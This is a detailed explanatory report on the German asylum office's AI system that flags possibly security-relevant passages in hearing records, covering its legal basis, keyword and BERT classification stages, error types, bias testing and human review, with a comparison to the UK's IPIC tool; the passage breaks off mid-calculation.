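# AI flagging of security-relevant facts in asylum hearings, and what it means that the human decides

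## Asylum hearings and the duty to report security matters

In an asylum hearing, a person seeking protection explains to a state official why they cannot return home. In Germany, the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge, BAMF) holds the hearing and decides the claim. It must also pass information about serious crime and security threats to the police and intelligence services, including information applicants give in their hearings. Since 2022, BAMF has used software called the "Assistenzsystem für Sicherheitsmeldungen" (assistance system for security reports) to scan the written records of hearings and mark passages that may fall under this duty. An official then decides whether to make a report. How much protection this human decision gives depends on what officials do with the marks, how often the marks are wrong, and whether the applicant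 or anyone else can correct a mistake.

### The hearing and its record

The hearing is governed by the reformed Common European Asylum System (GEAS in Germany), the main parts of which apply from 12 June 2026, according to *Das GEAS-Anpassungsgesetz vom 28. April 2026* (Informationsverbund Asyl & Migration, 2026), an overview from a German information network on asylum law. Stübinger (2026), in *Screening und Asylverfahren in Deutschland*, describes the hearing as still the core of the procedure. It should take place soon after the application is lodged, and can take place the same day. The applicant presents the facts and any documents, fills gaps and explains contradictions. BAMF may hold separate hearings on whether the claim is admissible and whether it is well founded, or combine them.

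A BAMF case officer conducts the interview. Case officers may hear applicants, decide claims or do both. BAMF must provide an interpreter and can add a cultural mediator. Interpreters need no formal training. It is enough for BAMF to have introduced them to the main concepts of protection law, for instance through a written guide. An applicant who has suffered gender-based violence can ask to speak only in front of women. A legal adviser may attend and intervene, but BAMF can require the adviser to wait until the end to do so.

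An intelligence officer sometimes attends the hearing as well. In March 2026 the federal government confirmed, in a written answer to members of parliament, that the domestic intelligence service (Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz, BfV) may attend hearings under section 25(6) of the Asylum Act (Bundesregierung, *Zusammenarbeit des Bundesamts für Migration und Flüchtlinge mit Geheimdiensten*, 2026). The government keeps no count of these visits. Bünger, Bock and colleagues (2026), whose Left party question of the same title prompted this answer, pointed out that such officers can ask their own questions. The record names everyone present, but the applicant receives a copy only after the hearing and so learns late who was listening. Both documents predate the June 2026 rules.

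BAMF now makes an audio recording of everything said in the hearing. The recording goes into the file, takes precedence in case of doubt and can serve as evidence on appeal. BAMF also produces a written hearing record, which may be a summary of the main points, a verbatim record or a transcript of the audio. A summary gives later readers and software less of the applicant's wording than a transcript does. In all three forms, the German text normally contains the interpreter's words, so a mistranslation can enter the file before anyone checks it for security matters.

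The applicant receives the written record before the decision and can comment, orally or in writing, on errors of content or translation. If necessary, an interpreter must translate the whole record back. Stübinger advises applicants always to insist on this. The applicant signs at the end but may refuse, for example because the record contains errors. BAMF then notes the refusal and can still decide the claim.

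Other evidence rarely replaces the applicant's own account. BAMF must also consider documents, the applicant's age, sex and other personal circumstances, and current information about the country of origin. It must arrange a free medical examination if the claim requires one. But country information describes general conditions, and a doctor who finds a scar may be unable to tell who caused it. The Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, a government answer of November 2023, gave court judgments and newspaper articles as examples of documents that mention a named person but do not prove that the applicant is that person. BAMF must therefore often rely on the applicant's statement, and its credibility, to establish what happened to the applicant, who did it and why.

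Applicants therefore have good reason to talk in detail about armed groups, prisons, routes, relatives and names. BAMF must guarantee privacy and confidentiality so that they can. Bünger and colleagues see a conflict between this duty and the interests of the security services, since applicants cannot know what an intelligence officer will do with a statement and may fear for themselves or their family at home. Their argument concerns officers attending the hearing, but it also applies to some extent whenever the record's contents are passed on later.

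### Two decisions from one record

In the first decision, BAMF determines whether the applicant qualifies for refugee status, subsidiary protection (for people who face serious harm but don't meet the refugee definition), asylum under the German constitution, or a national ban on deportation. BAMF informs the applicant of the result in writing. If it refuses protection, it must give reasons and explain how to challenge the refusal.

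A security report is information from an asylum file that BAMF passes to the police or intelligence services. Whether to propose one is a different question for the case officer, and depends on whether the record contains something that the law obliges BAMF to pass on. If it does, the officer proposes a report to the central security unit, which checks proposals before anything leaves BAMF. The information may concern the applicant or someone else, such as a militia commander, a smuggler or a neighbour.

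BAMF can grant or refuse protection whether or not a hearing produces a security report. A refugee whose story convinces the case officer may be a valuable witness for the same reason, and BAMF may reject a claim that contains nothing for the police. According to the Bundesregierung, from 2017 to February 2026 BAMF learned of nine asylum seekers who had been in contact with the BfV or the foreign intelligence service (Bundesnachrichtendienst, BND). Eight received protection and one case was still open. These were contacts with the services, not security reports, and contact with a German service can itself strengthen a claim by putting the person at risk at home. Still, the figures show that intelligence interest in a person does not normally end in refusal.

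### The legal duties and the exclusion grounds

When members of parliament asked in 2023 for the legal basis of the software, the Bundesregierung cited four statutes:

- Section 24(1) of the Asylum Act (AsylG) obliged BAMF to clarify the facts of a claim and gather the necessary evidence.
- Section 18(1) and (1a) of the domestic intelligence act (BVerfSchG) covers information for the BfV.
- Section 10(1) of the act on the military counter-intelligence service (MADG) covers information for that service, the MAD.
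- Section 9(5) of the act on the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKAG) covers information for that office, the BKA.

The last three are duties to pass on information, while Section 24 was a duty to investigate. The government interpreted Section 24 as including examining exclusion grounds, the rules that deny protection to someone who would otherwise qualify. It therefore partly justified the software under the legal basis for the protection decision, although the software's output is used for reporting.

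Parliament created the duty in section 18(1a) in 2002 as part of a counter-terrorism law. According to the question behind the Bundesregierung's *Die Arbeit des Sicherheitsreferats beim Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2022), BAMF must act on its own initiative. The duty covers indications of activities against the constitution, threats to security and the work of foreign intelligence services that BAMF comes across in its work. An internal instruction has regulated the procedure since 2012. The BND also receives reports, and Bünger and colleagues refer to a similar duty to report to it, but the government's 2023 list contains no separate provision for this.

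Part of that list is now out of date. The *GEAS-Anpassungsgesetz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), which adapts German law to the European reform, marks section 24 of the Asylum Act as repealed. BAMF still has to examine claims, because the amended section 5 designates it as the asylum authority under Regulation (EU) 2024/1348 and a new section 1(5) gives directly applicable EU law priority over the Asylum Act. But section 24 can no longer serve as the basis for scanning hearing records. The three transmission duties are in separate statutes.

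Security information can change the protection decision through the exclusion grounds. Following the 1951 Refugee Convention, these cover war crimes, crimes against humanity, serious non-political crimes and acts against the purposes of the United Nations. The German government said in March 2026 that BAMF uses information from the security authorities to examine, among other things, whether sections 3(2) and 4(2) of the Asylum Act and section 60(8) of the Residence Act (AufenthG) apply. Section 60(8) deals with people who endanger Germany's security or the public. Since June, section 3 of the Asylum Act has referred to Regulation (EU) 2024/1347 in place of the old German text. Section 60(8) still helps to define the "particularly serious crime" that can deprive a person of refugee status.

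Suppose an applicant says that he guarded a checkpoint for an armed group. BAMF may have to report this, and the case officer may also ask whether he took part in crimes that exclude him from protection. Exclusion requires a finding about his own conduct, in a reasoned decision that he can challenge in court. A report requires much less, because BAMF need not find him responsible for anything and may pass on what he saw others do.

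Some BAMF staff do both tasks. The branch offices have special officers for security (Sonderbeauftragte), who are experienced case officers with extra training and a basic security clearance. They decide ordinary claims, especially those in which exclusion grounds may apply, and serve as contacts for the central security unit. The German government counted 146 of them in February 2026, and 112 employees in the central unit. BAMF keeps no statistics on the reasons for its decisions, so it is unknown how often security information leads to a refusal.

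### What counts as security-relevant

In 2023 the Bundesregierung defined security-relevant matters broadly, as reliable information about criminal offences, above all serious and organised crime, offences against the state, and crimes under international law such as genocide or war crimes. It expressly included victims, witnesses and other evidence as well as possible perpetrators. The definition also covers any matter in which the federal intelligence services have an interest.

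An applicant who describes torture in a state prison may fall within the definition as a victim, and her cellmate as a witness. Facts that support a claim to protection can therefore also call for a report, but a report does not by itself imply that the applicant is under suspicion. The definition does not determine whether the receiving agency will treat the applicant as a witness.

The intelligence part of the duty is harder to define, since it depends on what the services want to know. The BfV departments that receive BAMF's information deal with right-wing and left-wing extremism, extremism linked to foreign countries, Islamism, espionage, cyber defence and the spread of weapons technology. The BND questions some refugees to obtain facts important for foreign and security policy, which need not involve a crime. In 2026 Bünger and colleagues asked what criteria case officers should use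 to refer cases to the central unit. The government pointed to older answers and declined to add anything.

Such a broad standard can produce reports that nobody needs. Transfers rose from 200 in 2013–14 to 4,787 in 2016–17. An official evaluation in 2020 found that the BfV struggled with the volume and complained of receiving too much information without real relevance. The Bundesregierung replied in 2022 that talks between the agencies, regular training and review by a second person had solved the problem. It could not support this with results, because the BfV does not record how many transfers prove relevant when its departments check them.

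### Routine checks of applicants' data

BAMF's security reports are separate from the far more numerous security checks under section 73(1a) of the Residence Act. In those checks, BAMF has the security authorities compare applicants of certain nationalities and groups against what they already know. The list of nationalities and groups is classified. For every check, the Federal Office of Administration returns one overall vote to BAMF, which is positive if there are no concerns and negative if there are security concerns or a ground for refusing protection. The Bundesregierung reported 312,430 such checks in 2023, 311,709 in 2024 and 258,500 in 2025. By comparison, BAMF transmitted security information to the BfV, BND, BKA and MAD roughly 8,000 times in 2025.

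A routine check uses a person's data to find out what the authorities have on file. It requires no suspicious statement, and for most people it can run without anyone reading the hearing record. In a security report, the authorities receive information from the asylum file that they may not yet know. The software is used only for these reports. The European reform has added a further check during screening, before the asylum procedure begins, in which the authorities examine whether a new arrival endangers internal security. As Stübinger explains, they normally have three days for a screening inside the country.

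### Flags and errors

A flag is a passage that the software marks as possibly security-relevant. The software can mark a passage that BAMF does not have to report (a wrong flag) or leave a reportable one unmarked (a missed passage). The official can then make a commission error by acting on a wrong flag, or an omission error by overlooking something because the software did not flag it. Automation bias, the tendency to give machine output more weight than it deserves, can lead to either error.

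In an invented case, a former bus driver tells the case officer that a gas bottle exploded in his kitchen and burned his hand. Later he mentions that he has recognised a man in his German accommodation as a guard who used to beat prisoners. The software marks the explosion, which is a wrong flag, and leaves the guard unmarked, which is a missed passage. If the case officer trusts the flag and proposes a report about the explosion, she makes a commission error. If she reads only the lines around the flag and misses the guard, she makes an omission error. If she reads the whole record, dismisses the explosion and reports the guard, neither software mistake affects the outcome.

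Real cases are seldom so clear. Tired officials overlooked things before BAMF had any software, so a missed report counts as an omission error in this sense only if the missing flag contributed to it. Whether a flag was wrong also depends on how security-relevance is defined. Anyone can tell that a flag on a kitchen accident is wrong, but for a remark about a border crossing or a military unit, the answer may depend on interests that the intelligence services do not publish.

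## How the German system selects passages from a hearing record

The German flagging system first searches the finished hearing record for key terms and cuts out a few sentences around each one. A language model then classifies each excerpt as relevant or not relevant, and the relevant ones become flags. The system can miss a reportable passage at either stage.

### From "Profilanalyse" to every branch office

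The system dates from the years after asylum applications in Germany rose to 476,649 in 2015 and 745,545 in 2016. According to *Digitalisierung des Asylverfahrens* (2026), a report by the federal audit office (Bundesrechnungshof), the federal and state governments agreed in September 2015 to digitise the asylum procedure further, and BAMF wrote its own plan for this a year later. Mrkaja's press investigation *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (2025) adds BAMF's reputation as a motive. In 2017 applicants challenged 73.4 per cent of BAMF's rejections in court and won in 22 per cent of cases. The sociologist Stephan Scheel, who has studied BAMF's identification technology, told Mrkaja that the office hoped technology would repair its reputation, though he was speaking about BAMF's software in general.

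BAMF was spending money on the flagging system by 2017. It named the project "Profilanalyse" (profile analysis), and members of parliament also knew it as "Gefährderanalyse", after the German police term for someone they consider capable of a serious politically motivated crime. The software was renamed "Assistenzsystem für Sicherheitsmeldungen" (assistance system for security reports) when it entered productive use. The later name fits better because, according to the federal government's 2023 description, the software classifies passages of text, and the process includes neither a profile of the applicant nor a risk score.

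The pilot ended in December 2021 and regular use began in 2022. In November 2023 BAMF was still introducing the system in its branch offices. Since January 2024 it has run at headquarters, in all branch offices and arrival centres, and in the units that revoke protection or handle Dublin cases, in which another European state may be responsible for the claim. The German federal government gave these details in March 2026. By then BAMF had changed the system's abbreviation from ASS to ASM. The system processes every type of asylum hearing.

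In 2026, Bünger and colleagues asked whether BAMF "still" used no software to detect security risks among asylum seekers, citing a government answer from 2022. They evidently read that answer as a denial that such software was in use, but the government later said the system went into operation in 2022. The government did not comment on the discrepancy. It may have regarded software that marks passages as different from software that detects risky people, or the system may have reached only a few offices when it gave the 2022 answer.

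BAMF spent 38.3 million euros on the system from 2017 to 2024. The Bundesrechnungshof gives no figure for 2025 or 2026. It criticised BAMF for leaving the system out of its IT framework plans. Federal authorities base their IT budgets on these plans, and the interior ministry can see from them what its agencies are building. BAMF replied that it listed only measures of particular importance in a given year. The auditors did not accept this as a reason to omit projects costing tens or hundreds of millions of euros.

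The auditors also found that the system was missing from BAMF's process handbook, which divides the asylum procedure into about 600 steps. Eighteen IT applications support the hearing alone, but the handbook did not show which data pass automatically from one to another. BAMF answered that its service instructions document the work fully, and promised binding rules for process documentation. The government had said in 2023 that BAMF continually updated the system's own technical documentation and user manuals. That could be true alongside the auditors' finding, since a manual for one application need not explain where it fits in the whole procedure. The auditors examined spending and planning and did not test the quality of the flags.

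### From the finished record to the key terms

An invented case shows how the stages work. A pharmacist describes her flight through an interpreter, and the German record contains these seven sentences, given here in English:

1. In the spring my sister and I took the bus to the capital.
2. We had been travelling for about an hour.
3. Before the bridge there was a militia checkpoint.
4. The men took two students off the bus, and then we heard shots.
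5. The driver told everyone to look at the floor.
6. I knew the man who gave the orders, because he used to be our neighbour.
7. My cousin has since seen him in Hamburg.

Once the case officer has saved and completed the record, BAMF's case-management system automatically forwards it to the flagging system, whether or not the officer suspects anything. If necessary, the software converts the record into machine-readable text. This makes little difference to a typed record, but a scanned page requires character recognition, which can misread a name or an abbreviation.

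The software may analyse the text before the applicant corrects it, and the government's 2023 account does not mention a second analysis after the corrections. If the pharmacist later explains that the interpreter confused a police post with a militia checkpoint, a flag based on the old wording could remain unless an official connects it with the correction.

The first stage then searches the text with semantic rules and dictionaries. Each reporting criterion, or category of matter that BAMF has to report, has its own dictionary. BAMF's specialist staff maintain the dictionaries, so they can add a newly founded armed group without retraining a model. The government has not published the list of criteria or the key terms, and it gave no example of a semantic rule. Such rules typically take into account the words around a term. The German word "Zug" can mean a train or a platoon, and a rule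 might count it only if a military word appears nearby.

Suppose the dictionary for war crimes contains the German words for "militia" and "checkpoint". The search then finds a match in sentence 3. But the interpreter could just as well have said that "some men had blocked the road" and called the militia by its local nickname. Sentence 3 would then contain no listed term, and the search would miss it, although the pharmacist had described the same event. Armed groups often have several names, and names from Arabic or Persian have several spellings in Latin letters. A dictionary can include many variants, but someone has to notice that a variant is missing before it can be added.

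The form of the record has a similar effect. A summary might state only that the applicant "was stopped on the journey and witnessed violence". The case officer who heard her knows the details, but the software has only the summary. Adding more general words such as "violence" to the dictionaries would catch more such cases, but that word appears in a great many asylum hearings, so the second stage would also have to sort out many harmless passages.

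### The excerpt around the key term

The software extracts a window of a few sentences around each key term, usually the sentence with the term and two on either side. The window for the match in sentence 3 runs from sentence 1 to sentence 5 and includes the shots but not the neighbour who gave the orders. If the dictionary also contains "shots", a second window runs from sentence 2 to sentence 6 and includes the neighbour. Sentence 7, which places him in Hamburg, is outside both windows, though it may be the most useful to the police.

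A short window keeps most of the applicant's life story away from the model and gives it text that is mainly about one event. The disadvantage is that five sentences may not contain everything the applicant says about that event. People return to an event after the case officer has asked about something else, or mention a date only once, at the beginning. Dates matter because, as the Bundesregierung explained, an event may be too old to report. If the applicant gave the year ten sentences earlier, the model classifies the event without it.

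The missing context can also concern the speaker's role. A young man's record might read: "They gave me a rifle. I stood at the checkpoint until evening. Nobody was allowed to pass." Half a page earlier, he said that the militia had taken him from his school when he was fifteen. Inside the window he looks like a voluntary guard, and only the earlier passage shows that he was also a victim.

### How the model classifies the excerpt

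The second stage uses BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) models, a type of neural language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018. A transformer is a neural network that represents each word as a list of numbers based partly on the other words in the text. "Bidirectional" means that the model uses the words both before and after. The German word "Zug", which can mean "train" or "platoon", therefore gets different numbers beside "station" than beside "commander", a distinction that a plain word search cannot make.

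Such a model learns in two phases. In pre-training, developers hide words in a large amount of ordinary text and adjust the network until it predicts them well. The model learns patterns of grammar and word use this way, but it has no category for reportable war crimes. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples labeled with the right answer for one task. The model calculates an answer for each example, and the training procedure changes its internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. BAMF uses a separate fine-tuned model for each reporting criterion, so the same excerpt can count as relevant to war crimes and irrelevant to smuggling.

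The task is binary classification, which means that the model assigns every window to one of two classes. In the usual design it first calculates a score *s* from the numbers that represent the window, and then converts this into a value between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

The software flags a window as relevant if *p* reaches a set threshold. A score of 1.1 gives a *p* of about 0.75, so the software would flag the passage with a threshold of 0.5 but not with one of 0.8. A lower threshold means fewer missed passages but more wrong flags. The government has not published BAMF's thresholds or said how it chose them. The value *p* refers only to the class of the text, not to the likelihood that the applicant has done something wrong.

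Suppose the war-crimes model classifies sentences 1 to 5 in the pharmacist's case as relevant. The software then alerts the case officer by e-mail and highlights the passage in the full record, where she judges it. If the model instead classifies this window as irrelevant, the passage stays unmarked unless it is flagged through another window or criterion.

Like the official definition of security-relevant matters, the model's two classes do not distinguish between witnesses, victims and perpetrators. A flag on the young man's account can therefore be correct even though the militia forced him to stand there. A willing guard's account would also count as relevant, so an official has to read further to tell the two cases apart.

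Negations and questions can also produce false matches. If the record includes the case officer's questions, "Were you ever a member of a militia?" contains a key term even when the answer is no. The BERT model is meant to reject such windows and can do so far better than a word list, but it may still misclassify a long or indirect answer, especially after translation.

Because the stages follow one another, their misses add up. Suppose, using invented figures, that a set of records contains 100 reportable passages, the dictionaries find 90 of them, and the models accept 80 per cent of those 90. The system then flags 72 passages and misses 28. A test of the models alone would show a miss rate of only 20 per cent, because it would leave out the ten passages that the dictionaries missed. In practice, a long passage may contain several key terms and so have more than one chance of being flagged.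 But improving the models cannot recover a passage for which the dictionaries never created a window.

### Training material, updates and monitoring

BAMF trained its models on about 50,000 anonymised text excerpts. The government said that BAMF had used no hearing records for training, but the excerpts were based on past hearings, so the statement means that BAMF did not feed in complete records. BAMF's data protection officer monitors the anonymisation, and the government says that no personal data go into the training. The Bundesregierung's August bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026), deals with wider powers to train AI on personal data.

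Fifty thousand excerpts may be ample for fine-tuning, depending on how they are divided among the criteria. If BAMF had 20 criteria and divided the excerpts equally, each model would have 2,500 examples. A rare criterion could have far fewer, and some of those would have to be irrelevant passages so that the model can learn to distinguish them from relevant ones. The government has not published the number of excerpts for each criterion.

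It has also not explained who decided which excerpts were relevant. This matters because a fine-tuned model reproduces the decisions in its training material. If BAMF took those decisions from old security reports, the models would also have learned from years when the domestic intelligence service complained that it received too much irrelevant information. If trained staff reassessed the excerpts, the models would reflect their standard.

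BAMF's data analysis unit and the central security unit continue to update the models with new excerpts, and they also monitor and adjust the system. Involving the security unit helps because its staff know what the law requires and which reports they reject. But if the new excerpts come mainly from passages that the software has already flagged, the models will get better at sorting familiar material and improve little at finding what they miss. Officials can mark further passages themselves, which would help if BAMF uses them for training, but the government has not said whether it does.

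BAMF monitors the system through a web page that shows, for each reporting criterion or key term, how many documents the system has processed and how many led to a report. If the word "checkpoint" occurs in 400 records and staff report eight of them, the term may be too general, or the model behind it may accept too many passages. A term that occurs in 40 records and leads to 20 reports looks more useful. Staff can use such differences to revise a dictionary.

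The page is less useful for finding missed passages, because a record that contains none of the listed key terms is not counted in any term's figures. The number of reports also depends on what officials chose to do, so a high share could mean that a term is well chosen or that officials follow its flags too readily. The share therefore cannot replace an error rate, which BAMF does not record.

In 2023, the government said in reply to a question that there was no scientific monitoring of the system, and that BAMF's general programme and project management handled risk and quality. The two units that maintain the system therefore also oversee it.

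### Does leaving out sex and origin prevent bias?

The government said the system should not be unintentionally biased because it uses only a small extract of the plain text and receives no personal data, such as the applicant's sex or country of origin.

The models receive no separate field for nationality, so they cannot use one to rate a Syrian's record as more suspicious than a Georgian's. If two applicants' windows contain exactly the same words, they get the same result, whatever else their files say. The short window also removes much of the biography that might otherwise influence the classification. The law obliges BAMF to report certain matters wherever the applicant comes from, so a system that examines only the description of events seems to suit the task.

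Taken literally, however, the claim is too broad. BAMF forwards the entire hearing record, which is full of personal data, to the system. The system searches the whole record for key terms and later displays it to the case officer. The government can reasonably mean only that the models do not receive sex and origin as separate items of information.

The text can still reveal where the speaker has lived and the speaker's sex. A passage that mentions Aleppo, the Taliban or a payment in Iranian tomans gives strong clues to where the speaker has lived. Ordinary German words can also reveal sex: a female teacher is a "Lehrerin" and a male one a "Lehrer". Even without such words, a passage about compulsory military service is more likely to come from a man. During fine-tuning, a model can learn to associate these clues with relevance if they often occur together in the examples. Anonymisation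 may remove some of the clues, but removing the names of places and armed groups also removes information that may show why a passage is reportable.

The dictionaries can produce differences between applicants before any model is involved. If staff have listed thirty names of armed groups from one country and three from another, the software will create more windows for applicants from the first. Interpreters may have the same effect, because the search does not work well for a language whose interpreters mostly paraphrase the standard German word for a checkpoint instead of using it.

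More flags for one country are not in themselves evidence of bias, because applicants from a country at war may have more crimes to report. For example, two countries might each have 1,000 hearing records. In the first, 200 records contain reportable matter, and the software flags 180 of these and 80 of the other 800. In the second, 50 records contain reportable matter, and the software flags 45 of these and 95 of the other 950. The software flags 260 records for the first country and 140 for the second, but for both it misses 10 per cent of the reportable records and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest.

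Now suppose that the dictionary fits the second country badly, and the software finds only 30 of its 50 reportable records and flags 190 of the harmless ones. The software now misses 40 per cent of that country's reportable records and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others, twice the first country's rate. But the total flagged rises to 220, closer to the first country's 260, so a comparison of totals would suggest that the system had become more equal.

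To find out whether the system treats groups differently, BAMF would have to compare these error rates by country of origin, sex and preferably interpreting language. These details are already in the asylum files, so BAMF could make the comparison without giving them to the models. Staff would need to read a sample of complete records from each group, including records without flags, and decide independently what was reportable. The federal government has published no such comparison, and in March 2026 it said that BAMF does not keep figures by country of origin for the information it passes to the police and intelligence services.

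## What the case officer can do with a flag

A flagged passage leaves BAMF in a security report only if the case officer proposes the report and an employee of the central security unit confirms it.

### From the e-mail to the security agencies

After the automatic e-mail, the case officer opens a page on BAMF's intranet, where she sees the flagged passages in colour within the whole hearing record and rates them. The Bundesregierung listed three possible ratings in 2023:

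- "Helpful and reportable". The officer in the pharmacist's case would probably choose this for the shots at the militia checkpoint.
- "Helpful but not reportable". The government's example is an event too far in the past.
- "Not helpful and not reportable". This would suit a flag on a checkpoint where a policeman only looked at the pharmacist's bus ticket.

Officers cannot rate a flag as unhelpful if the passage is reportable. An officer who noticed the shooting during the hearing and already meant to report it still has to call the flag helpful. The ratings therefore cannot show how many reports BAMF would have missed without the software. The last rating is also hard to interpret, because it covers misread key terms, translation errors and remarks that the officer considers harmless.

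The officer can mark any other passage as reportable. She can also propose a report when the software has flagged nothing, as the German government confirmed in March 2026. She uses the flagging system whether or not there was a flag, because it has become the central interface for reports to the security unit. But without a flag she gets no e-mail and has to think of reporting herself.

Trained staff in the central security unit check each proposal, and BAMF sends it to the responsible agency only after they confirm that it is reportable. In February 2026 the unit's 112 employees belonged to a security group of about 240, and the 146 special officers for security worked at 48 locations. Nuremberg had eleven and Berlin ten, but nine offices had only one, so a single illness can leave an office without its specialist. The special officers can advise a colleague who is unsure about a flag,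 but the government's account of the workflow includes no separate step for them, such as an approval.

In 2025 BAMF made 7,966 transmissions to the four federal agencies: 4,224 to the BKA, 2,125 to the BfV, 1,616 to the BND and one to the MAD. That is about 71 for each employee of the central security unit, which suggests the staff have time for a real check. The figure is only a rough guide, because it leaves out the proposals the unit rejected, whose number the government has not published, and the employees probably have other duties.

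The 2026 answer introduces these figures with the words "In Auswertung des Assistenzsystems", roughly "from the evaluation of the assistance system". This wording doesn't show that flags prompted every transmission, because the government also uses it for figures going back to 2017, five years before regular use began, and reports without a flag now pass through the same interface. BAMF doesn't count the reports that began with a flag.

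### The work before and after the software

Before 2022, case officers had to notice reportable facts themselves, in the hearing or when they read the record. They evidently noticed many, since BAMF sent the security authorities 14,769 reports in 2018 and 6,274 in 2021, according to the 2023 answer. It sent 7,901 in 2022, the tool's first year of regular use. The newer counts for the four federal agencies add up to only 3,670 for 2022, so the two series cannot be combined.

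The older series gives about 68 reports per 1,000 asylum decisions in 2018, 42 in 2021 and 35 in 2022. Reports per decision therefore did not rise in the software's first year. This does not mean that the software was useless, since BAMF was still introducing it in the branch offices and applicants in 2022 may have had different things to report.

Case officers now judge the passages the software has selected as well as those they notice themselves. If a long record contains one reportable remark near the end, a flag can lead the officer straight to it. She also has to check flags on harmless remarks, which takes time she would not have spent before. Whether she saves time overall depends on how many flags are wrong and how thoroughly she still reads the rest of the record.

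The government has published no observations of officers at work, so the flags' effect on a case officer's attention can only be inferred. Colour can help a tired officer find a sentence she would have missed. It can also lead her to read the coloured passages closely and skim the others. A record without flags may have a stronger effect, because no e-mail arrives and she may conclude, perhaps wrongly, that there is nothing to report.

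Time pressure makes it more tempting for a case officer to read only the passages flagged in colour, instead of using the flags alongside a complete reading. In August 2026 the Bundesregierung wrote that in many places the migration administration lacked the capacity to process cases within a reasonable time, though it was describing the administration as a whole, not the handling of flags.

The software may also change the officer's sense of responsibility. Before it was introduced, nobody could easily tell whether she had overlooked a remark or had considered it and decided against a report. Dismissing a flag is a visible decision, and it may look worse than an oversight if the passage later turns out to be important. She may therefore propose doubtful reports to protect herself and count on the central security unit to stop the unnecessary ones. The unit's staff may trust her judgement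 because she has met the applicant. Each side would then rely on the other for the careful check. It is not known whether BAMF's staff behave like this, and the government has not said whether the system stores ratings under the officer's name.

Members of parliament asked in 2023 how BAMF deals with automation bias and with confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The government cited special training for case officers and the two-stage review, which it said counteracts blind trust in AI.

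The second check can stop a report that rests on a wrong flag. It does little about omission errors, because the central security unit checks only what case officers propose. If an officer wrongly dismisses a flag or overlooks an unmarked passage, the unit receives no proposal. The government has also not said whether the unit's staff read the whole record or only the marked passages. If they read only the marked passages, they could confirm a report about the young man at the checkpoint without learning that the militia had taken him from his school at fifteen.

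### Adding passages and asking questions

BAMF's case officers can add to what the software flags, so the common objection that human reviewers can only edit or discard the machine's output does not apply to them. If a flag is too narrow, the officer can mark passages outside it, such as the sentences about the neighbour in the pharmacist's record or the earlier passage about the school in the young man's. She can also report something that the software missed altogether.

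This answers part of the objection. Adding a passage is probably much more work than rating one, because the officer has to read the record and recognise the passage without help. She also does not choose what the software flags. If a key term keeps producing wrong flags, she has to dismiss them one by one until other staff change the dictionary.

The case officer also cannot simply ask the applicant to clarify, because the software analyses the record only after the hearing has closed. Suppose the flag makes her wonder whether the neighbour commanded the militia or only passed on someone else's orders. During the hearing, she could have asked this in one question, with the interpreter in the room. Afterwards, she has to write to the pharmacist or arrange another hearing. The pharmacist can comment on the written record before the decision, but is unlikely to address a question nobody has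 asked.

In 2023 the government defended examining applicants' phones before the hearing by arguing that a later examination would in some cases require another hearing and prolong the procedure. By the same reasoning, an officer will often settle a doubt about a flag without asking the applicant. A report does not require certainty, so she can also propose one and leave the open question to the police.

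### How a flag can affect the asylum decision

The officer who rates the flags may also decide the claim, and since the software runs as soon as the record is complete, she will usually see the flags before she decides. Some influence on the decision is legitimate. If a flagged passage suggests that the applicant took part in torture, the officer has to examine whether an exclusion ground applies, however she came across the passage.

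A flag could also influence the officer without the decision showing it. Although the software also flags the accounts of victims and witnesses, she may come to think that something is wrong with the applicant. If he later gives two different dates for the same arrest, she may suspect that he is hiding something, when she would otherwise have assumed that he had misremembered. The decision would mention the dates but probably not the flag, so neither the applicant nor a court could tell what had made her suspicious.

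There is no direct evidence that this happens at BAMF. Without statistics on the reasons for its decisions, the office could not easily detect such an effect. A flag could instead help the applicant, if it draws the officer's attention to an account of torture that she had read too quickly and she realises that it supports the claim. But her task on the page is to judge whether the passage is reportable, which is unlikely to make her think about protection.

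BAMF could reduce the risk by having someone else rate the flags, or by asking the officer to record her view of the applicant's credibility before she sees them. But a colleague who did not attend the hearing knows less about what the applicant meant, and information about an imminent attack cannot wait until the officer has written her assessment.

Information from a hearing could also return to the asylum decision through the security agencies. If an agency has stored a statement that BAMF reported from a hearing, a later routine security check on the applicant could in principle return a concern based on that statement. An officer who mistook this for independent confirmation would count the applicant's own words twice. It is unknown whether this happens, or how often.

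### Unequal effort: the British tool IPIC

An official may be free to choose any option on a screen and still find one of them much less work. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called IPIC ("Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases") for immigration enforcement. Its "business rules" use fixed conditions, not machine learning, to select records and recommend an action for staff to consider, such as a step towards removing someone from the country. The Home Office told the ICO, the British data protection authority, that IPIC was meant to save staff time searching for the next case or action.

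Caseworkers accept or reject each recommendation, and in some versions they can also put it on hold. *Automating the hostile environment*, an October 2024 analysis by the London privacy rights group Privacy International, reported that officials had to explain a rejection but not an acceptance. The group asked what would stop staff with targets and backlogs from simply approving recommendations. Its 2025 formal complaint, *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office*, repeats this account and applies it to all the business rules.

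The complaint comes from the same organisation, so it is not independent confirmation. But it draws on the Home Office's own training guides, which the ministry released after freedom of information requests. The dated guides are from 2023. It is therefore credible that the rule existed, at least then.

The rule's effect on caseworkers is less certain. Privacy International calls such features "design nudges" and argues that they encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. It infers this from the design, and testing it would require figures on how often staff accept recommendations, including wrong ones. The Home Office should be able to produce at least the overall acceptance rate, because IPIC records whether staff accept or reject a recommendation, and managers can generate activity reports covering up to six months.

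A simple calculation shows why the inference is plausible. Let *p* be the probability, in the caseworker's opinion, that a recommendation is wrong. Let *L* be the cost that the caseworker attaches to a mistake in either direction, and *c* the effort of explaining a rejection, measured in the same units. Accepting then has an expected cost of *pL*, and rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L* + *c*. A caseworker who wants to keep the cost low rejects only if

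*pL* > (1 − *p*)*L* + *c*, which means *p* > 1/2 + *c*/(2*L*)

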